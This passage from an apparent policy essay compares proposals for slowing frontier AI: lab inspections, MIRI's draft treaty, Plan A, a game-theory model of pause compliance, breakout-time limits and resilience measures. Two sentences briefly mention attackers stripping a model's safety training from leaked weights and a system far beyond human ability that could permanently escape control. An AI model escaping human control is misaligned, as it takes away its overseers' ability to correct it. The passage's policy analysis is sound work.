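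A research ban requires evidence about what people are doing as well as how they are using their chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes one way to get it, called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read their messages, work logs and code, but not change anything. This would probably be enough to detect a large forbidden project at a known company, but it wouldn't help find an unknown laboratory. It would also show each country the other's best methods, and Coe and Vaynman blame this kind of exposure for the failure of many arms control talks.

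MIRI acknowledges that under the agreement the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It also concedes that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but thinks the current course creates more. That comparison depends on how governments would use the new powers, which MIRI can't know. Police looking for clusters worth $500,000 would search university departments and small companies as well as big developers.

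The search might eventually reach people's homes. At a threefold yearly improvement, the authority would have to lower the cluster limit from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years to provide the same protection. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader who didn't want anyone else to control what people could do on their own computers objected strongly to the idea that manufacturers might one day modify phones and laptops so they couldn't train AI. Current proposals don't go that far, but falling hardware requirements would push governments in that direction.

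MIRI believes its design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that they lack the political will. It has also outlined stages leading up to the full agreement.

### Growing the legal stock of chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to compute. In its scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve slowly until 2035, pause at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group estimates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if neither government acted.

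During the slowdown, both countries hold back algorithms, which could leak to a covert project. They also build more chips under joint inspection, so a hidden stock matters less every year. If a violator hides 1% of the world's AI chips and can't get more, and legal capacity doubles every year, the hidden share will be about 0.03% after five years.

If the agreement collapses, governments could use the legal chips to race faster than before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, calls these chips "dry tinder". In the same example, each government would have 32 times as many chips as when the agreement began. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the new race would start almost six times as fast. The agreement would have delayed the race by five years but left governments less time to react once it began.

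A variant called Plan A* would restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. A participant in the discussion of the scenario's release thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project considers it one of about five plans that can compete with its own. Plan A* would leave less compute for a future race, but any hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

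*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests whether two rival countries would keep to a pause while their compute grew. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Compute doubles every six months even while both countries pause. A year into the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it would need 5.7.

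Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. In the example, each country scores 2.5 if both comply and 1 if they race. A country that advances secretly scores 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1 if the other detects it in time and restarts. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection, p, satisfies

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. If monitoring would uncover a violation at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of a discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires m × w to be about 0.383.

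Monitoring at a rate of m discoveries a month costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate they need 6.9 months of warning, but 18.9 months into the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below that.

| Change to the example | How long both countries can sustain the pause |
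|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. This doesn't show that Plan A would fail, because Gan chose the scores and costs for illustration and says no evidence guides some of them. Gan's violator also uses its whole national programme, whereas Plan A is designed to keep covert projects small. But the model supports Davidson's concern, because as legal compute grows, a violator can break the agreement faster by using the declared chips.

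A 32% chance of detection may deter a calculating government, but it leaves a 68% chance that a secret advance succeeds. Governments that wanted to cut that chance to 10% would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for in the example.

Plan A also requires research to be transparent, so that outsiders can judge risks and spot violations. One commenter on its release proposed instead making it a crime to share important advances and limiting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances. The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. Another commenter argued that if inspectors from both countries worked in each other's laboratories and someone discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both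 governments would know it and could use it secretly. Secrecy might then keep the method from small groups without making the agreement between the two governments any safer.

### A limit measured in months

Negotiators could also start with the warning time they want and work backwards, as they did with Iran in 2015. They would limit models and chips so that a violator would need, say, two or three years to reach the dangerous capability. They would tighten these limits whenever a leak or discovery shortened that time.

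A simple version of the calculation is

T = D / (E × C)

where T is the breakout time in years. D is the compute needed to get from the best permitted model to the dangerous one with the methods known when the agreement starts, E is the improvement in efficiency since then, and C is the compute a violator can use in a year. Suppose D is 10^26 FLOP and a violator could assemble 4,000 H100s, which perform about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. At the start, breakout takes 1.9 years. If someone leaks a method that doubles efficiency, it takes just under one. The authority could restore the margin by halving the number of chips a violator could get, or by withdrawing the best permitted models until D had doubled.

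This design addresses falling resource requirements and works even if everyone knows the limits. It can also work if a violator starts in secret, as long as the others have time to respond. Gan's example shows why the limits need to change. A one-year deadline for detecting violations would be adequate on the first day of the pause, when catch-up takes 12 months. A year later, catch-up would take only 8.6 months, so inspectors who found a violation after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late.

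Nobody can measure D or E well. If the estimate of D/E could be off by a factor of three either way, a calculated breakout time of 1.9 years could really be eight months or almost six years. Aiming for two or three years provides some protection, but the error could easily be larger than a factor of three. Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains in a single year runs from 2 to 50. An AI system that speeds up research would make the calculation harder still, because part of D might shrink as the violator progressed.

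Withdrawing a model may not work either, since hidden copies can survive and published weights can't be recalled. Developers can therefore always start from at least the best public model. At that point the authority could only restrict chips further. Businesses that depended on a withdrawn model would resist, perhaps with good reason, if the only evidence of danger were an estimate of how long someone else would take to build another one.

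### Preparing for the capability to spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor putting most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that effective nonproliferation would take unprecedented international coordination, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures could then affect everyone.

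Their case is strongest for harms where someone other than the model's developer is better placed to intervene. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same message went to thousands of strangers. The provider's filter also works whichever model wrote the message, so the spread of models doesn't defeat it.

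On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first American export control on a model rather than on chips, and argue that such controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

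*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) groups defences by when they take effect. Some make a harmful use less likely, some stop it from doing damage, and others limit the consequences. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, prosecutors can deter attackers, engineers can fix the software, and backups and paper records can keep the wards running. The paper presents such adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. Adaptation becomes more important as the number of developers grows and controls become less practical.

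The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also wants to prepare for both possibilities. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* responds to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour work on both defences and verification technology. They chose measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proved less dangerous than feared. But they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides.

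The main objection to relying on resilience is that some defences take longer to put in place than the capability takes to spread. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that the time before open models catch up, whether three months or eighteen, is too short to serve as a safety strategy. It adds that attackers can cheaply remove a model's safety training once they have its weights.

How serious this is depends on the harm. Early access to a new model can help software companies fix flaws before attackers catch up, but hospitals and water companies may need years to replace old equipment. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was very fast for a vaccine but too late for many of the people who died in 2020. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could be in place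 before an attack, and would reduce the damage from many germs even if nobody knew which one was coming.

Controls and defences can therefore make each other more useful. If a defence takes 24 months to build and a capability spreads in six, society is exposed for 18 months. Controls that delayed the spread by another year would cut the exposure to six months, even if they eventually failed. But the delay helps only if a defence is possible and people use the time to build it. Backups and vaccines will do little to reassure anyone who believes that a system far beyond human ability could permanently escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is a realistic prospect, which is part of their disagreement with MIRI.

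### How the designs compare

The table rates each design against the five premises of the argument that controls will fail, and by its cost and requirements. The ratings are judgements that assume governments carry out each design competently.

| | Hardwired pause | MIRI draft | Plan A | Breakout-based pause | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Knowledge spreads** | Little effect on methods | Ban on some research | Slower research, but open results | Tighter limits after leaks | Little attempt to stop it |
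| **2. Resources needed fall** | Serious weakness over ten years | Slower fall if the research ban works | Slower fall | Limits fall too | Little attempt to stop it |
| **3. Small projects are hard to see** | Fewer usable chips over time | Very small clusters still hidden | Covert projects small by comparison | Extra warning time | Defences work against hidden attackers too |
| **4. Permitted and forbidden work look alike** | Much better if the chips work | Better for training, hard for research | Better with open research and audits | Still a problem | Matters less |
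| **5. The response comes too late** | Large training runs take months | Low limits give more time | Warning time shrinks as compute grows | Main purpose of the design | Depends on defences being ready |
| **Cost** | High for chipmakers and developers | Very high | High, with more AI in use | High and unpredictable | Spread across society |
| **Civil-liberties risk** | Low at first | High | Moderate | Rises as limits tighten | Usually low |
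| **Needs US-Chinese agreement?** | Yes, for the full ten years | Yes, then nearly everyone else | Yes | Yes, to cover both | No |

None of the four agreements has been tried. The HC1 is a working example of one component of the hardwired pause, but it runs a small model and doesn't show whether governments could find the old chips. Plan A exists as a scenario with supporting models. The breakout-based pause has a nuclear precedent, but there is no reliable way to calculate breakout time for AI. Resilience is the only one that consists mainly of measures people already use, such as software updates and backups, although nobody has tested them against widely available AI systems much stronger than today's.

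Companies have tried smaller measures on their own. Anthropic has postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its smaller research projects have continued. The postponement shows that a leading developer can bear a short delay, but it doesn't test inspection, punishment or a rival's willingness to stop.

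Analysts disagree about how badly the United States needs an agreement with China. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. Distillation, proven methods and leaked ideas help them keep up, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own more safely than many people think. That supports a modest slowdown but not a ten-year pause, because Chinese companies could eventually do the research themselves even with nothing left to copy.
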